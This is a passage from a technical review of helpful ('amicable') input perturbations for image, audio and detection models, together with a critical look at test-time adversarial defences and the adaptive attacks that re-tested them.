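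Pestana and colleagues were more interested in solid objects, whose makers know exactly what they are. They used a differentiable renderer, a program that draws a 3D object and lets gradients pass from the picture back to the object's surface. This let them optimise a patch for many viewpoints and lighting conditions at once. They tested five virtual objects, including a car and a traffic sign, from three views each. The classifier recognised the object in seven of the 15 views without a patch, and in seven with patches designed on flat pictures. With the 3D patches, it recognised the object in all 15 views, with confidences from 0.54 to 0.97. The tests were simulated, so printed patches might do worse.

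Transfer was again better for small changes. Pestana and colleagues altered parts of a virtual car's surface using one of four models, then tested the altered car on the other three. With a setting of 0.01 and ten steps, those models recognised the car in 13 of 36 trials. With 0.1 and 50 steps, they recognised it in only three. One of the four models, InceptionV3, already recognised the unaltered car from two of the three views, so part of the better result came from the car's original appearance. With the larger changes, InceptionV3 failed from every view unless the changes had been computed on it.

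"Beneficial perturbations" are a different method with a similar name. In *Beneficial Perturbation Network for Defending Adversarial Examples*, Wen, Rios and Itti (2020) store the perturbation in the network's biases, the constants that each layer adds to its outputs. They compute it from the correct labels during training and then use the same perturbation for every picture, so the network needs no label at test time. This isn't an amicable perturbation in the sense used here, because it doesn't change the input.

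The reported protection is hard to believe. A network trained only on clean pictures from a small version of ImageNet kept 44.37% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3, while an ordinary network fell to 0%. That budget is about 77 levels out of 255, nearly ten times the usual 8. Another network, trained only on perturbed pictures, scored 79.92% on perturbed pictures and 20.69% on clean ones. Results like these often mean that the attack failed to find useful gradients. Two minus signs in the printed equations also cancel out, so the update as written changes the biases in the direction that raises the loss. Either this is a misprint or the method is closer to adversarial training than its name suggests.

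### Perturbations that help people

Perturbations computed on a network trained to resist attacks can change what people see, while those computed on an ordinary network hardly do. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2025) used such a network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, to make animals easier for people to recognise. The perturbations raised the network's logit for the correct class, which is its score before conversion to a probability. The total change to a picture, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its 150,528 values, was capped, and the largest limit was 20. If those values run from 0 to 1, this is an average change of about 13 levels out of 255 per value, similar to the maximum for the weak aid.

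In the main test, 62 people saw each picture for 17 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 kinds of animal. They were right 75% of the time for the original pictures and 84% for the most strongly perturbed ones, with the largest gains on difficult pictures. Three standard ways of improving photographs, including the automatic setting in Adobe Lightroom, had no significant effect on accuracy, although they changed the pictures more than the perturbations did.

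Perturbations from an ordinarily trained network had a negligible effect on people, so the ones that Kim and colleagues computed would probably not help human viewers either. In a smaller test with 20 people, raising the logit worked better than lowering the cross-entropy loss, as Kim and colleagues did. Cross-entropy gives a weak gradient once the model is confident, even if the picture is still hard for a person.

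The animal test has the same limitation as the amicable aid, because the researchers used the correct label to alter the pictures. Talbot and colleagues avoided this in a second set of experiments by perturbing only the teaching pictures. Novices learned to tell apart four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion or two kinds of colon tissue. They practised on 128 pictures with feedback, then took a test of 40 unaltered pictures. The perturbations were strongest in the first block of 16 pictures, halved with each new block and stopped after the sixth. In the full method, the researchers also showed the easiest pictures first, using the network's logit to judge difficulty. The table gives test accuracy for the two tasks in which they tested the parts of the method separately.

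| Practice pictures | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 38% |
| Perturbed, strongest first | 58% | 45% |
| Perturbed, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Unaltered, easiest first | 49% | 44% |
| Unaltered, mostly easy, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Perturbed and easiest first | 60% | 47% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time in both tasks. Talbot and colleagues report gains of 58% and 72% for the full method, measured as increases in the margin above guessing. These gains equal 13 and 9 percentage points. In the colon task, the margin rose by 33%. Practice also took 20 to 23% less time.

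These are real gains in recognition, because nobody used the labels of the test pictures to change them. Perturbing the practice pictures does require their labels, but a teacher normally has those. The perturbations may not be necessary, though, because showing mostly easy, unaltered pictures worked as well. Combining the two methods did not improve accuracy significantly over either alone. Most groups had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

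The perturbations can also mislead learners. In one picture, the method added what looked like a second antelope. Strong perturbations turned harmless moles into similar smooth blobs, which hides how much real moles vary. In an early trial with 16 people, the perturbations started at 20 instead of 8, and the learners' accuracy dropped suddenly once the perturbations stopped. Talbot and colleagues suspect that these learners had come to rely on exaggerated features that are less clear in real skin lesions. The lesion pictures also come mostly from people with pale skin, so perturbations that make a melanoma look more typical might make it harder for trainees to recognise one on darker skin.

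## Do amicable perturbations work in other tasks?

Kim and colleagues tested the amicable aid only on image classifiers. They listed other tasks under future work in the 2021 version of their paper. They wrote that adversarial perturbations exist for tasks besides classification, citing the attacks by Xie and colleagues on segmentation and detection and those by Choi and colleagues on super-resolution, and added that "we believe that the same will apply to the amicable aid". They left this conjecture out of the conclusion of the final version, published in 2023. Salman and colleagues had made a similar prediction in 2020. They argued that helpful changes could work on any system that is vulnerable to harmful ones, because the same technique computes both.

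The weakest form of the conjecture is almost certainly true, because an amicable perturbation is a targeted attack whose target is the right answer. Attackers with access to a model's weights have made speech recognisers transcribe sentences the attackers chose, and depth estimators output maps they chose. They could presumably have chosen the right sentence or map.

It is less clear how much a model gains, whether the gain survives compression or printing, whether it transfers to other models, and how much of the correct answer the helper must know in advance. The published tests differ most on the last point. For songs and downscaled images, researchers computed each perturbation from the full correct answer. For object detectors, they made one patch for each kind of object, and for a drone's landing pad, they used a single pattern regardless of the drone's position.

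### Songs that are easier to take apart

A producer who mixes a song has the separate recordings of the voice, drums and bass. Informed source separation makes use of this. The producer sends extra data with the song, and a specially designed separator uses the data to recover the parts. In *Amicable examples for informed source separation*, Takahashi and Mitsufuji instead kept an existing separator unchanged and perturbed the song to suit it. They minimised

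L(ν) = ‖f(x + ν) − y‖₂² + λC(ν)

Here x is the mixed song, ν the perturbation, f the separator and y the true parts. C is the loudness penalty from the earlier attack on separators, computed here over 93-millisecond stretches. Unlike that attack, computing an amicable perturbation requires the true parts.

Takahashi and Mitsufuji give three reasons why helping might be harder than harming:

- An attack can move the output away from the true parts in many directions, but an aid has to move it towards them.
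- The loss may be flat near the correct output and steep farther away, which leaves an aid less to gain than an attack.
- The search for an aid may be more likely to get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse although a better solution exists elsewhere.

The squared error in their loss illustrates the second reason. An output that is off by 2 has a loss of 4. If a perturbation can move the output by 1 in either direction, an adversarial perturbation can raise the loss by 5, to 9, while an amicable one can lower it by 3, to 1.

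How loud an amicable perturbation can usefully be is also limited to some extent by the task itself, because a loud perturbation is one more sound for the separator to deal with. Even so, the researchers found they needed the penalty to get reliable improvements.

The researchers tested ten-second clips from 50 songs, using 300 optimisation steps for each perturbation. They computed the amicable perturbations on Open-Unmix HQ, a version of Open-Unmix trained on uncompressed audio. The table shows signal-to-distortion ratios in decibels, averaged over vocals, drums, bass and the remaining instruments.

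| Separator | Original song | Aided song | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Unmix HQ | 5.24 | 7.21 | 1.97 |
| Open-Unmix | 5.20 | 6.10 | 0.90 |
| Demucs | 5.09 | 5.16 | 0.07 |
| D3Net | 5.63 | 5.66 | 0.03 |

A gain of 1.97 dB means the distortion has about 36% less energy relative to the music. All four parts improved, with gains from 1.69 dB for bass to 2.21 dB for the remaining instruments. The average gain in the paper's abstract is 2.23 dB, which doesn't match these figures and may come from a louder perturbation.

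The perturbation was very hard to hear. Forty audio engineers compared two clips with the original and tried to pick the one identical to it. They were right 51% of the time at a perturbation level that gave a gain of more than 2 dB, and 49% of the time at a quieter level.

The gain also largely survived MP3 compression. Nearly all of it remained at 256 kilobits per second, and 1.57 dB remained at 128. Carlini and Wagner had to make their attacks on speech recognition much louder to withstand MP3 compression. But they needed the recognizer to output an exact sentence, which a small disturbance can spoil, while a gain in sound quality can shrink without disappearing.

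The aid hardly transfers between separators with different designs. Ordinary Open-Unmix gained nearly half as much as the target, but it has the same architecture, and its training data differed only in the high frequencies. To help several separators, the producer has to include each of them in the loss:

L(ν) = Σᵢ αᵢ‖fᵢ(x + ν) − y‖₂² + λC(ν)

The perturbation is amicable for separator i when the weight αᵢ is positive and adversarial when αᵢ is negative. Takahashi and Mitsufuji tried both kinds of perturbation on Open-Unmix HQ and on a version of Demucs trained on 150 extra songs.

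| Aim | Change for Open-Unmix HQ | Change for Demucs |
|---|---|---|
| Help both | +1.63 dB | +2.09 dB |
| Help Open-Unmix HQ and harm Demucs | +1.62 dB | −6.21 dB |

Perturbations that made Demucs separate songs worse barely reduced the quality of Open-Unmix HQ's separations. A record company could therefore release songs that separate well in its own karaoke app and badly in a rival's, if it had the rival's model when computing the perturbation.

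Demucs lost three times as many decibels from the perturbation that harmed it as it gained from the one that helped it, though the two were about equally strong. This fits the prediction that harming is easier than helping. But each perturbation also had to help Open-Unmix HQ, so neither shows the most that a perturbation could harm or help Demucs.

### Small pictures that enlarge better

Amicable perturbations are of little use in ordinary super-resolution, because someone who has only the small picture doesn't know the correct large one. In image rescaling, a sender shrinks a picture to save space and a receiver enlarges it again. This avoids the problem because the sender has the original when preparing the small version.

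Xu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Downscaled Representation Matters*, tested such an aid on IRN and HCFlow, two systems trained to do both the shrinking and the enlarging. Write y for the original picture, g for the shrinking network and f for the enlarging one. The method has three stages:

1. Perturb the original to minimise L(f(g(y + δ_y)), y), so that shrinking and enlarging it gives a closer copy of y.
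2. Shrink the perturbed original to get a small picture, x.
3. Perturb the small picture to minimise L(f(x + δₓ), y).

The first and third stages each take 15 gradient steps. Both compare the result with the unperturbed original, so making the picture easier to reproduce but less faithful does not help. The table gives the PSNR in decibels after shrinking pictures to a quarter of their width and height and enlarging them again.

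| Test set | IRN | IRN with aid | HCFlow | HCFlow with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set5 | 36.19 | 36.63 | 36.29 | 36.99 |
| Set14 | 32.67 | 33.21 | 33.02 | 33.56 |
| BSD100 | 31.64 | 32.03 | 31.74 | 32.22 |
| Urban100 | 31.41 | 31.76 | 31.62 | 32.00 |
| DIV2K | 35.07 | 35.20 | 35.32 | 35.36 |

With HCFlow, the gain was 0.70 dB on Set5 (about 15% lower mean squared error) but only 0.04 dB on DIV2K (about 1% lower).

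Picture size may explain much of this difference. Xu and colleagues limit the square root of the sum of the squared changes to 0.3, apparently regardless of picture size. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels, about the size of those in Set5, shrinks to one with 12,288 colour values, while a DIV2K picture of 2,040 by 1,356 pixels shrinks to one with 518,670. If the perturbation spreads evenly, each value in the larger picture can change only about a sixth as much. On a 0 to 1 scale, that would be an average of about a tenth of one level out of 255, and saving the shrunken picture as an ordinary image file would remove most of it. Repeating the experiment with a limit that grows with picture size would test this explanation.

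Most of the benefit seems to come from perturbing the small picture. When IRN halved the width and height of Set5 pictures, perturbing only the small picture added 0.46 dB, perturbing only the original added 0.38 dB, and perturbing both added 0.68 dB. The changes to the small picture were mainly along outlines and at corners, where enlarging networks often lose fine detail. They probably give the network information about that detail, much as a perturbation can give a classifier the label. This makes a classifier's accuracy scores misleading, but here it is the purpose of the method, since the sender wants the receiver to recover the original.

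The sender does all the extra computation. Preparing a picture with 15 steps took about four seconds, while enlarging it still took 0.03 seconds. Five steps gave most of the gain, and going from 15 to 20 brought no further improvement.

In one example, an amicable perturbation raised the PSNR by 1.29 dB and an attack lowered it by 0.93 dB, so attacks don't always have the larger effect. But this was a single image, and elsewhere the paper gives 0.93 dB as the improvement. Choi and colleagues did far more damage to super-resolution networks with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

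Xu and colleagues computed new perturbations for each system. Their results show that the method works on both IRN and HCFlow, but they don't show that a perturbation computed for one helps the other. A sender who doesn't know which network the receiver has can't count on these gains.

### Patches that make objects easier to detect

An object detector has to identify objects and locate them. Si, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Angelic Patches for Improving Third-Party Object Detector Performance*, designed patches to help with both. They imagine a pedestrian who can't change the software in self-driving cars but can wear a patterned raincoat that helps the cars detect them in fog, just as reflective clothing helps human drivers see them.

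Each kind of object has its own patch, which starts as a blank square of 16 by 16 pixels. The method repeats four steps over many photographs:

1. Paste the patch onto the middle of every object of that kind, scaled to half the shorter side of the object's box.
2. Add artificial bad weather, such as frost, or leave the photograph clear.
3. Compute the detector's loss J, which combines the error in the boxes with the error in the confidence scores.
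4. Update the patch p with a reversed FGSM step, p ← p − ε · sign(∇ₚJ).

When patches overlap, the method updates only the visible parts. The table shows results for Faster R-CNN on COCO photographs with artificial frost, averaged over buses, cups, people, bottles, bowls, laptops and chairs. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds.

| Patch | Precision without | Precision with | Recall without | Recall with |
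|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with frost | 14.0% | 22.0% | 27.0% | 41.1% |
| Trained on clear photographs | 14.3% | 17.8% | 26.6% | 37.9% |

The patches helped even when they were trained without frost, though less. The gains varied widely between objects. Si and colleagues report in their supplementary material that a patch trained with frost raised average precision from 9.8% to 25.3% for laptops, but only from 12.8% to 13.8% for cups.

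These digital tests give the detector considerable help. The patch depends on the kind of object, and it also gives clues to the box's position and size, because it sits exactly in the centre and its size depends on the box's shorter side. Si and colleagues also tested patches placed at random points within the boxes and still found an improvement, so the exact position can't account for all of the gain.

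Printed patches are a better test, because nobody can scale them to fit each box. The researchers filmed four kinds of object in four places, with and without a patch, keeping the movements as similar as they could. The table shows how often the detector found the object with high confidence and an accurate box when the images had frost, averaged over the four places.

| Object | Faster R-CNN, no patch | Faster R-CNN, patch | SSD, no patch | SSD, patch |
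|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 5% | 36% | 4% | 21% |
| Person | 57% | 75% | 35% | 56% |
| Bottle | 35% | 76% | 8% | 51% |
| Laptop | 10% | 37% | 11% | 49% |

SSD is a detector that predicts all its boxes in one pass. Across the four objects, the average gain was about 29 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 30 for SSD. In clear images, Faster R-CNN already found the objects 97% of the time and the patch made no real difference, but it raised SSD's detection rate from 81% to 88%.

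These gains are large, but the patches' training had included frost, which makes the test easier. Si and colleagues also say the patches still need tests under natural changes in conditions. Their main comparisons are between a patch and no patch, so they don't show how much a plain bright square would have helped.

How well a patch transfers to other detectors depends on how many detectors the researchers used to train it. Patches trained on Faster R-CNN did not work well on SSD, and vice versa. On FCOS, RetinaNet and YOLOv5, which were not used in training, the Faster R-CNN patches gave small improvements and the SSD patches did worse. When the researchers trained a single patch by alternating between gradients from Faster R-CNN and SSD, it helped on both and on the three unseen detectors. Because this patch helped across several designs, it is less likely to be exploiting a quirk of one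 network.

Si and colleagues note that helping is harder than attacking here too. An attack can cause a miss by spoiling either the class or the box, but a helpful perturbation has to get both right. A patch that makes a detector more confident it has found a person might also have side effects. For example, someone could stick one on a lamp post and perhaps make cars brake unnecessarily. Si and colleagues found that patches didn't reduce average performance on other objects, but they call for more realistic tests of whether patches interfere with the detection of pedestrians who don't wear one.

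### Labels on objects and a pattern on a landing pad

Salman and colleagues used image classifiers to compare computed patches with simpler alternatives. They made one patch for each ImageNet class and pasted it at a random place, angle and size on pictures of that class. A patch covering 5% of the picture raised accuracy by 26.3 percentage points on clean pictures and by an average of 31.7 points under 15 kinds of corruption, none of which the researchers had used to design the patches.

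Such a sticker works rather like a barcode, since someone has already chosen it to match the object. The researchers therefore also tried QR codes, with software that reads them, and found them much less reliable under the same corruptions. Fixed random patterns also did worse than the computed stickers, even though the researchers had trained a classifier to recognise them. The computed stickers evidently use features that the classifier already responds to, and these features survive fog or blur better than an arbitrary code does.

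Printed stickers also helped the classifier recognise real objects, each photographed in 18 poses. It recognised a toy racing car in 22% of the poses without a sticker and 83% with one. The rate rose from 22% to 44% for an eggnog container, from 39% to 56% for a coffee pot and from 67% to 83% for a toy warplane. With so few poses, each photograph changes the rate by almost 6 percentage points.

The drone test is more informative about other tasks, because the landing pad's pattern can't contain the answer. The model has to estimate how far the drone is from the pad in two directions, and these distances change as the drone moves while the pattern stays the same. Salman and colleagues adapted an ImageNet classifier to output the two distances, then trained and tested it on a set of 20,000 images from AirSim, a flight simulator. They then froze its weights and optimised the pad's pattern to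 lower the mean squared error of the model's estimates.

In the simulator, a controller used the estimate from each new camera picture to steer the drone towards the pad until it landed. Drones landed faster and more reliably on the optimised pad than on the standard one in tests that included simulated bad weather. This is good evidence that an amicable perturbation can improve a measurement, and the actions based on it, without anyone knowing the correct answer for each picture.

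However, this evidence comes from one model in one simulator, and the model had to find a landing pad whose appearance the researchers controlled. They compared the optimised pad with a standard one. Robots often use printed markers designed for software that estimates position, and a pad with such a marker would be a stricter comparison. Salman and colleagues say that these markers have short detection ranges and lose accuracy at some angles, but they did not test one on the landing pad. They also did not test the optimised pad with a real drone.

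### One helpful frame in a video

There appears to be no published test of an amicable perturbation on a video action recogniser. It would need only a small change to the one-frame attack by Hwang and colleagues. For a clip X with correct label y, the aid would change only frame i and subtract each step:

Xᵢ⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = Xᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ − (ε/N) · sign(∇ᵢJ(X⁽ⁿ⁾, y))

Here ∇ᵢJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of frame i, and the other frames do not change. The two clipping operations of I-FGSM follow each step, as in the attack.

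The frames most vulnerable to attack should also be the most useful to aid. This is an inference from the linear approximation behind FGSM. Let Sᵢ be the sum of the absolute values of the loss's derivatives with respect to the pixels in frame i. For a small enough ε, an attack on that frame raises the loss by about εSᵢ and an amicable perturbation lowers it by about the same amount, so both have the most effect on the frame with the largest Sᵢ. In I3D and SlowFast, the most useful positions should therefore recur every four frames, as the vulnerable ones do. In ir-CSN, frames at the ends of the clip should be only slightly more useful than the rest.

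The symmetry holds only for small changes. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.01. An amicable perturbation can lower the loss by at most that 0.01, while an attack can raise it without limit. An experiment should therefore use clips that the model misclassifies. Correcting these errors may be harder than causing new ones, because an attack on a Kinetics-400 model succeeds with any of the 399 wrong labels, while an amicable perturbation must produce the one correct label.

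A useful experiment would apply an amicable perturbation to each of the 32 frames in turn and compare the share of clips corrected at each position with the fooling rate there. It should also perturb the same clips towards randomly chosen wrong labels. If this works as often as correcting them, the result shows only that perturbing one frame can change the model's prediction. If the corrections succeed more often or need a smaller perturbation, the rest of the clip probably contributes evidence for the right label.

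Even an amicable perturbation that works might be hard to use. A publisher who knows what a video shows could add a frame that helps a platform's recogniser label the video correctly. But if the platform averages its predictions over several clips and the frame falls in only one, the frame can't overturn a confident wrong label, for the same reason that a one-frame attack fails against a confident correct one. Shuffling the video's frames weakens the attack and would probably weaken the amicable perturbation too.

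### Segmentation, depth and speech

None of these studies tests an aid on segmentation, depth estimation or speech recognition. *Self corrective Perturbations for Semantic Segmentation and Classification* (2017) uses a related method to perturb a segmenter's input, but it computes the gradient from pseudo-labels instead of the correct ones, so it doesn't directly test the conjecture.

If the correct labels are available, the DAG attack on segmenters would need little change to produce amicable perturbations. The amicable version would raise the score of the correct class for each mislabelled pixel and stop targeting the pixel once its label is right. As with universal aids for classifiers, one perturbation has to suit many predictions at once, and correcting a pixel on one side of an outline could cause its neighbour on the other side to be mislabelled. An experiment should therefore count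 newly wrong pixels as well as corrected ones.

In depth estimation, the attack by Wong and colleagues already accepts any target map, so a researcher could give it the true distances. The attack shifted whole scenes by 10% very accurately, so a network that makes everything look 10% too near should be easy to correct. Errors confined to people might be harder to correct, since the attack was much less accurate when it moved people alone. An amicable perturbation for a single photograph would have little use, because anyone who has measured the true distances no longer needs the estimate. A fixed pattern on a road sign or loading bay would be more useful, for the same reason as the landing pad.

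In speech recognition, the person preparing a recording often knows the correct transcript. A broadcaster with a script could perturb the audio to minimise the recogniser's loss for that transcript and so reduce mistakes in automatic captions. Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech output arbitrary wrong sentences every time, and correcting a nearly correct transcript should need a smaller change. The main doubt is whether the perturbation would transfer, because perturbations aimed at an exact sentence rarely work on another recogniser, and the broadcaster doesn't choose which one a viewer's phone uses. A test should therefore take recordings that several recognisers transcribe badly, compute the perturbation on one recogniser and measure the word error rate on the others.

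## Can a perturbation help when nobody knows the right answer?

Computing an amicable perturbation requires the correct output, which is usually what people run a model to find. A few people have it in advance: a sender who holds the original, a designer who controls the object and a teacher who knows the label. For everyone else, researchers have tried replacing the correct output with something available at test time, such as the model's own prediction. These methods can undo some attacks, but most lose their advantage once the attacker takes them into account, and they rarely improve results on unattacked images.

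### People who already have the answer

Salman and colleagues themselves raise the obvious objection that someone with precise control over every pixel could simply write the correct label into the picture. Ten bits are enough to identify one of 1,000 labels, so the lowest bits of ten colour values could hold the label, changing each value by at most one level. But the receiver would need software to read those bits, whereas an amicable perturbation works on the receiver's existing model.

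Whether a sender should attach the answer or perturb the input depends on the size of the answer. The separate recordings of a song's four parts take about four times as much data as the mix. A perturbation adds no data, but it improves the separation by only about 2 dB. Attaching a class label or a transcript adds very little data and gives the exact answer, so a perturbation makes sense in those cases only if the attached text wouldn't reach the model, for example because a loudspeaker plays the recording.

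A designer controls the object but not the weather, the background or the camera, so whatever identifies the object has to be visible on it. QR codes did worse than computed patches in tests by Salman and colleagues, and printed position markers need a vision system built to look for them. Changes that help people see an object, such as painting a landing pad bright yellow, may not help a model. In a flight simulator, a computed texture made a virtual jet easier for a classifier to recognise in both clear and bad weather. A plain white jet, meant to be easier to see, did worse than the jet in its standard colours.

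A teacher can't replace the perturbation with the answer, because learners must eventually manage without either. In the experiments by Talbot and colleagues, learners also got the answers as feedback, and the perturbation was meant to draw their attention to useful features.

### Reinforcing the model's own guess

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, add a layer in front of a classifier that treats its first guess as correct. For each picture x, the layer does the following:

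1. Run the classifier and take its most likely label, ŷ.
2. Start with a perturbation γ of zero.
3. Lower the loss for that label with the step γ ← γ − α · sign(∇L(f(x + γ), ŷ)), and repeat this K times.
4. Classify x + γ.

This method is the amicable aid with ŷ in place of y. Most tests used two steps of 0.15 on the 0 to 1 scale, so a value could change by up to 0.3, or about 77 levels out of 255. The change can be large because nobody needs to look at the result.

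The layer can't correct a mistake. Suppose an attacked picture of a dog gets a probability of 0.90 for "cat" and 0.08 for "dog". The layer takes "cat" as the label and lowers the loss for that label from 0.105 (−log 0.90) to perhaps 0.010, which raises the probability of "cat" to 0.99 and leaves at most 0.01 for "dog". It reinforces a narrow error too, such as 0.48 for "cat" and 0.46 for "dog". The layer also raises the probability of correct answers, so accuracy on clean pictures barely changes. For the strongest CIFAR-10 classifier in the tests, it was 88.25% with and without the layer.

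Yet that classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 60.53% to 79.21% at a budget of 8/255. The layer makes it harder for the attack to find a perturbation that works. For example, if a small change to a picture lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.70 to 0.66, an attacker who can measure that drop knows to continue in the same direction. If the layer raises both probabilities to 0.9999, the drop almost disappears. Accuracy rose even more, from 4.8% to 72.7%, for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network under a black-box attack with 10,000 queries.

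Alfarra and colleagues concede that any perturbation that fools the original classifier also fools the one with the layer, so an attacker who has the original can ignore the layer. The researchers call this the least realistic case, since commercial services often hide their models. They also prove that one black-box attack needs more queries when the layer is present, but the proof assumes that the layer moves the picture along the same direction the attacker has just tried.

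Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, showed that an attacker doesn't need the original model either. Their attack, RayS, uses only the final label, so inflated confidence doesn't affect it. With 10,000 queries per picture, accuracy under attack was 66.6% both with and without the layer. This leaves little reason to use the layer, even in the setting its designers considered most realistic.

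### Repairing a picture without a label

In *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) use a self-supervised contrastive loss, which a model can compute from pictures alone, without relying on the classifier's guess. The loss is low when two altered copies of one picture, such as different crops, have similar features and copies of different pictures have dissimilar features.

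For example, suppose two crops of a dog have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to another picture. With the scaling that Mao and colleagues use, and only one other picture in the comparison, the loss is about 0.02. If an attack changes the similarities to 0.5 and 0.4, the loss rises to about 0.47. Mao and colleagues found that attacks on a classifier do raise the contrastive loss, even though the attacker never aims at it. The defence tries to bring it back down:

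minimise Lₛ(x + r), subject to |rᵢ| ≤ 2ε for every entry i

Here x is the picture as received, r is the repair, Lₛ is the contrastive loss and ε is the attacker's budget. The defence adds random noise to the picture, takes 40 gradient steps and classifies the result. The only extra training is for a small network that computes the contrastive features from clean pictures.

Unlike the anti-adversary layer, this method can change a wrong label to the right one. The gains were modest against most attacks. A defended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy rose from 62.30% to 64.64% under PGD and from 60.22% to 67.79% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, another classifier's accuracy rose from 28.68% to 31.36% under PGD. The defence has to treat clean pictures the same way because it can't distinguish them from attacked ones, and accuracy on clean pictures often drops as the permitted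 repair gets larger.

Mao and colleagues also offer a proof that the repair raises the upper limit on accuracy, but they assume that the self-supervised labels contain information about the class that is missing from the attacked picture. That seems doubtful, since those labels only record which crops came from the same picture, and they are the same for a dog as for a cat. Even if the assumption were true, a higher upper limit would not guarantee higher accuracy.

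### What adaptive attacks found

Mao and colleagues designed an adaptive attack that raises the classifier's loss while keeping the contrastive loss low. It did worse than an attack that ignored the defence, and they concluded that attackers lose whether or not they account for the defence. It is more likely that the adaptive attack was weak, as in the test of temporal shuffling on video.

Croce and colleagues instead ran the defence, computed the classifier's gradient at the repaired picture, and applied it to the attacked picture as if the repair had changed nothing. For example, if the defence turns a value of 120 into 123, and raising the 123 would increase the loss, the attacker raises the 120. This shortcut is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They also averaged the gradient over the defence's random choices. Accuracy fell to 58.4%, slightly below the 59.4% of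 the same classifier without the repair. They had to compare fewer pictures at a time than Mao and colleagues did, which may have weakened the defence, but their version of it matched the original results under the original kind of attack.

They also found why the gain under AutoAttack had looked so large. AutoAttack returns the original picture when it fails to fool a model. Mao and colleagues had run AutoAttack on the classifier alone and then passed the results to the defended version, so most of the "attacked" pictures were clean.

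The table shows six input-altering defences from the nine that Croce and colleagues re-tested. All results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column compares how long the same model takes to classify a picture with and without the defence.

| Defence | What guides the change | Reported accuracy | Re-tested | Without the defence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | The model's own top label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
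| Hedge Defense | Raising the loss for all labels together | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Contrastive repair | Similar features for altered copies | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| AID-purifier | A network trained to spot perturbed pictures | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Online purification | The same output for two altered copies | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Denoising purification | A model of what clean pictures look like | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

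The last defence added protection to an ordinary network, but adversarial training adds more and requires no extra computation when the model is in use. A picture that normally takes 10 milliseconds to process takes about four seconds at 407 times the usual computation. Mao and colleagues show that stopping after a few steps keeps part of their gain, though only against attacks that don't take the defence into account. The anti-adversary layer needs much less computation, with three forward and two backward passes for two steps.

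### From one label to a label for every pixel

Contrastive learning suits pictures of a single object. Two crops of a street may show a bus and a tree, and there is no reason for their features to match. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* (2022), a later paper from the same line of work, replaces the contrastive loss with a property that also applies to segmentation. If someone flips a photograph, the features should flip with it. Written out, with h for the features and t for the change to the picture:

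h(x) = t⁻¹(h(t(x)))

The defence applies eight changes to the picture: four resizings, two small rotations, a flip and a colour shift. It undoes each change in the resulting features, compares them with the features of the unchanged picture, and adjusts the picture to make the two sets of features agree better. A feature map of 100 by 100 positions gives 10,000 comparisons for each change, whereas a contrastive loss compares only whole pictures. The defence doesn't need an extra network.

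The table shows accuracy for the ImageNet classifier and mIoU for the segmenters, without and with the defence.

| Model | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier, adversarially trained | 51.5 → 49.3% | 26.5 → 32.2% |
| Cityscapes segmenter, adversarially trained | 53.2 → 48.7% | 26.6 → 29.7% |
| Cityscapes segmenter, ordinary training | 58.3 → 38.0% | 1.3 → 30.8% |

The defence gives the ordinary segmenter a large gain under attack but also a large loss on clean pictures. If mIoU is treated as a simple average, the defence raises the overall score only when more than about 41% of the pictures are attacked. For the adversarially trained segmenter, the figure is about 60%. The adversarially trained segmenter without the defence is also a better choice than the ordinary one with it, since it scores 15 points higher on clean pictures and only 4 points lower under attack.

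The paper also reports gains for instance segmentation, in which a model finds and outlines each object separately. Its tests include the BPDA attack, which lowered the defended model's accuracy on ImageNet from 32.2% to 30.4%, still 3.9 points above the undefended model. On Cityscapes, BPDA did slightly less damage than plain PGD, so the segmentation result needs a stronger test.

### Moving away from a suspicious answer

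Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, defend CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by finding the text description that fits it best. Their counterattack does nearly the opposite of the anti-adversary layer. It changes the picture so that its features move away from their current values, which may be wrong, using a loss from an attack that needs no label.

Such a push could ruin a clean picture, so the defence first checks for signs of an attack. Xing and colleagues found that small random noise changes the features of an attacked picture unusually little. The defence adds noise of up to 4/255 and measures how far the features move relative to their size. If they move by 20% or more, it leaves the noise in place and does nothing else. Otherwise it takes a few gradient steps to change the picture so that its features move away from the original ones.

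The table gives average accuracy over 16 collections of pictures. The attacker has CLIP's weights but doesn't know about the defence.

| Defence | Clean | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Random noise | 61.6% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Anti-adversary, adapted to CLIP | 57.4% | 12.0% | 0.5% |
| Hedge Defense | 56.6% | 13.8% | 1.2% |
| Combining nine flipped and cropped views | 61.8% | 33.3% | 7.8% |
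| Counterattack | 59.8% | 39.2% | 20.6% |

The adapted anti-adversary layer must sometimes change the predicted label, because it lowers clean accuracy and corrects some attacked pictures. The original layer was designed not to change labels. When the adapted layer raises a picture's similarity to the best-fitting description, it may raise the similarity to another description even more.

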